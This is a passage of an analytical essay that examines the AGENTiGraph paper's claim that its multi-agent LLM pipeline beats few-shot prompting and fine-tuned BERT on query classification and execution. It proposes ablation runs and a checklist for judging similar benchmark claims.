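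The two prompts could differ in several ways that matter. The pipeline's prompt asks the model to list the key concepts and describe the query's wording before it gives the label, which is a short form of chain-of-thought reasoning within one call. It also asks for an explanation, but after the label, too late to affect it. Zhao and colleagues describe the baseline only as direct prompting with "a small set of labeled examples". They don't say how many examples they used, how they chose them, or whether the prompt allowed any analysis before the answer.

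The choice of examples may be especially important because the types overlap. The pipeline's prompt uses "Is word embedding a prerequisite for understanding BERT?" as an example of judging a relation, but the prompt that generated the queries about what to learn first includes a sample question on whether it is important to know about convolutional neural networks before text classification. A model given only the names of the types would have trouble telling these apart. The remaining 7.02 points correspond to about 246 queries, or half the queries of one type, so an example that clarified one such boundary could account for much of the difference.

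The pipeline's own examples aren't ideal either. They cover only the first three types, and the one about word embeddings could lead the model to misclassify some queries about what to learn first. A prompt with one good example for each type might beat both systems.

### Execution success is better evidence

The later steps can affect execution success, so the 9.73-point remainder there is more relevant to the claim. Part of it probably comes from better classification, since a system that misreads a request is less likely to carry it out. As a rough estimate, suppose that execution succeeds only if the label is right. The few-shot prompt then succeeds on 78.05 / 85.32 = 91.5% of the queries it classifies correctly, and the pipeline on 87.78 / 92.34 = 95.1%. Raising the few-shot prompt's accuracy to the pipeline's level would add

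(92.34 − 85.32) × 0.915 ≈ 6.4 points,

which leaves about 3.3 points for everything after the first step. A wrong label may sometimes still lead to a valid output, so this split is only a guide.

Those 3.3 points have possible causes other than the division into steps. The baseline's examples were "for intent classification", while each of the six later prompts in the pipeline has an example of its own task, such as a plan or a database query. The pipeline can also query the graph and revise a query after seeing the result. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the few-shot prompt had access to the graph, what counted as a valid output for a system without it, or how many calls or tokens were used. A pipeline that runs its first six steps makes at least six calls per query, so the comparison would also need a baseline with the same compute.

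AGENTiGraph argues that its planning and reasoning agents help close the gap between understanding a request and carrying it out. With GPT-4, the gap between classification accuracy and execution success fell from 7.3 points with the few-shot prompt to 4.6 in the pipeline. But with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 8.5 points with a zero-shot prompt to 11.3 in the pipeline. Execution success was about 86% of classification accuracy in both Llama setups, so nearly all of that model's execution gain could come from better labels.

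### The headline uses another model

The 95.12% in the AGENTiGraph abstract is the pipeline's accuracy with GPT-4o, which has no few-shot baseline. That accuracy is 9.80 points above few-shot GPT-4, but 2.78 of those points come from switching the pipeline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy was 83.34%, and we can only guess how it would have done with examples. If examples had added 6.87 points, as they did for GPT-4, it would have reached 90.2% and the pipeline would lead by 4.9 points. If they had removed the same share of errors as they did for GPT-4 (32%), it would have reached 88.7% and the pipeline would lead by 6.5 points.

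Zhao and colleagues also point out that the pipeline improved every model's accuracy, by 11 to 21 points. The improvement therefore isn't peculiar to one model, but each gain is measured against a zero-shot prompt, and adding examples to that prompt could also help every model. The two Llama models gained the most, 20 and 21 points, and a few-shot baseline would be most informative for them.

### BERT at 61.5%

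The fine-tuned BERT classifier learned from 500 labelled queries, about 71 per type if they were evenly distributed. It reached 61.50% accuracy, below even the smallest model's zero-shot score of 62.34%. Zhao and colleagues omit its execution success because it "performed poorly".

Classifiers usually do much better with this many labelled examples. Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2021), in *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT on 525 labelled texts from each of five datasets. It averaged 89.9% when the texts were chosen at random. The closest match to this task is TREC-6, which sorts questions into six types. BERT reached 96.8% on it when an algorithm chose which questions to label. Most of the other datasets are easier because they have only two classes, but fine-tuned BERT reached 83% on BANKING77, which has 77 intents, with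 ten labelled examples per intent.

The AGENTiGraph queries ought to be fairly easy for a classifier, too. Each type of query came from a separate prompt with a few fixed samples to imitate, so each type probably has recurring phrases that BERT could learn. The low score therefore suggests a problem with the training or the labels. The 500 labels may have come from the original TutorQA, which has no free-form questions. BERT would then never predict free-form, the seventh type, and couldn't score above 6/7, or 85.7%. Training settings that suit a larger dataset could also lower the score a lot. Zhao and colleagues don't report the source of the labels or the settings.

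The pipeline's 31-point lead over this classifier is therefore weak evidence about supervised learning. A well-trained BERT can't query the graph, but it could replace the pipeline's first step and pass its label to the later ones. If execution success didn't drop, this would save AGENTiGraph one LLM call per query.

### What the evidence supports

With GPT-4, the complete AGENTiGraph system outperformed one particular few-shot prompt by about seven points in classification and ten in execution, and neither lead is likely to be due to chance. The results therefore support the limited conclusion that the examples in that prompt don't account for the whole gain.

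Zhao and colleagues go further and credit the remainder to multi-step reasoning and modular design. The evidence doesn't support this for classification, where the label seems to come from a single call. This explanation is possible for execution but unproven, since examples, graph access and compute may all have differed. The results also don't show that the gain is independent of in-context learning, because several of the pipeline's agents use few-shot prompts and no run removes their examples.

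These standards are demanding for a demonstration paper. The University of Tokyo's *Two of our demonstration papers were accepted to CIKM 2025* (2025) describes the AGENTiGraph paper as one. It is five pages long and mainly presents a working tool, which users rated about 6 out of 7 overall. Zhao and colleagues recognized the problem with their zero-shot baselines, added a few-shot control on a matching model, and published a table showing how much of the gain the control recovers. They also printed their prompts, which anyone outside the team needed to trace the label to the first step. The weak point is one sentence of interpretation, which a few more runs could test.

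### The smallest set of further runs

Nobody can now repeat the GPT-4 comparison exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining GPT-4 snapshots, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, another of the five models, in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. Only the two Llama models have open weights and will remain available. Llama 3.1 70B is the better choice for a rerun, ideally alongside one current model.

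Three runs on the same queries would be enough to start with:

- **Run A** is the published pipeline. The researcher saves the label from the first step, the final label and every output.
- **Run B** is the same pipeline without its nine examples (three in the first prompt and one in each of the others).
- **Run C** is a single agent with all the pipeline's instructions and examples in one context and the same access to the graph. It states the type of query, then works in a plain loop until it has an answer.

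Run A is necessary because old scores can't be paired with new ones query by query. If run C scores lower than run A, a fourth run gives the single agent the pipeline's token budget.

| Result | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| In run A, the later steps never change the label | Classification accuracy measures one prompt and can't show an effect of structure |
| In run A, the later steps correct many labels | Structure helps classification, by the difference between first and final accuracy |
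| C matches A on execution | Instructions, examples and graph access explain the lead, and the separate steps add nothing measurable |
| C beats A on execution | Dividing the work does harm |
| C trails A but catches up with A's token budget | Extra computation explains the lead |
| C trails A even with A's token budget | Dividing the work helps this model on this task, as Zhao and colleagues claim |
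| B matches A | The pipeline doesn't need its examples, so they can't explain its lead |
| B falls well below A, and C matches A | The examples matter and the structure doesn't, so the gain is largely in-context learning |
| B falls well below A, and C trails A even with A's token budget | The pipeline needs both its examples and its structure |

Claiming that one system matches another requires a margin chosen in advance, such as two points. If two systems disagree on 10% of the 3,500 queries, the confidence interval for their difference is about ±1 point, which is narrow enough to test that margin. A smaller study of about 470 queries, or 67 of each type, would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference if the systems disagreed on 15% of them. Drawing these queries from as many different batches as possible would reduce near-duplicates.

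The most important measure is also the least clear, so the researcher also has to define what counts as a valid output before the runs and have someone judge the outputs without knowing which system produced them.

### A checklist for similar claims

A reader can answer most of these questions from a paper and its appendix, without running anything.

1. Is the claim about the whole system or about its structure? A comparison of complete systems can support only the first.
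2. Which step produces the output that the test scores? If it comes from one call, the score can't show that later steps help.
3. Do the pipeline and the control use the same version of the same model? Calculate the gain from those rows and ignore the headline until then.
4. How many examples does each side have, and do they cover every class and every step?
5. Does the pipeline's prompt contain definitions, format rules or a request for analysis that the control lacks?
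6. Could the control use the same tools, documents and databases?
7. How many calls and tokens does each system use per case? If the pipeline uses several times as many, look for a control with the same budget.
8. Did the researchers tune the control as carefully as the pipeline, on cases outside the test set?
9. Is there a run of the pipeline without its examples?
10. If there is a supervised classifier, where did its labels come from, and is its score plausible for that number of labels?
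11. Is the remaining difference larger than its 95% interval, allowing for related cases? Repeated runs help here, since the same model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) notes.
12. Are the scores arithmetically possible for the stated number of cases?
13. Are the prompts and the result for every case public, and can anyone still run the model?
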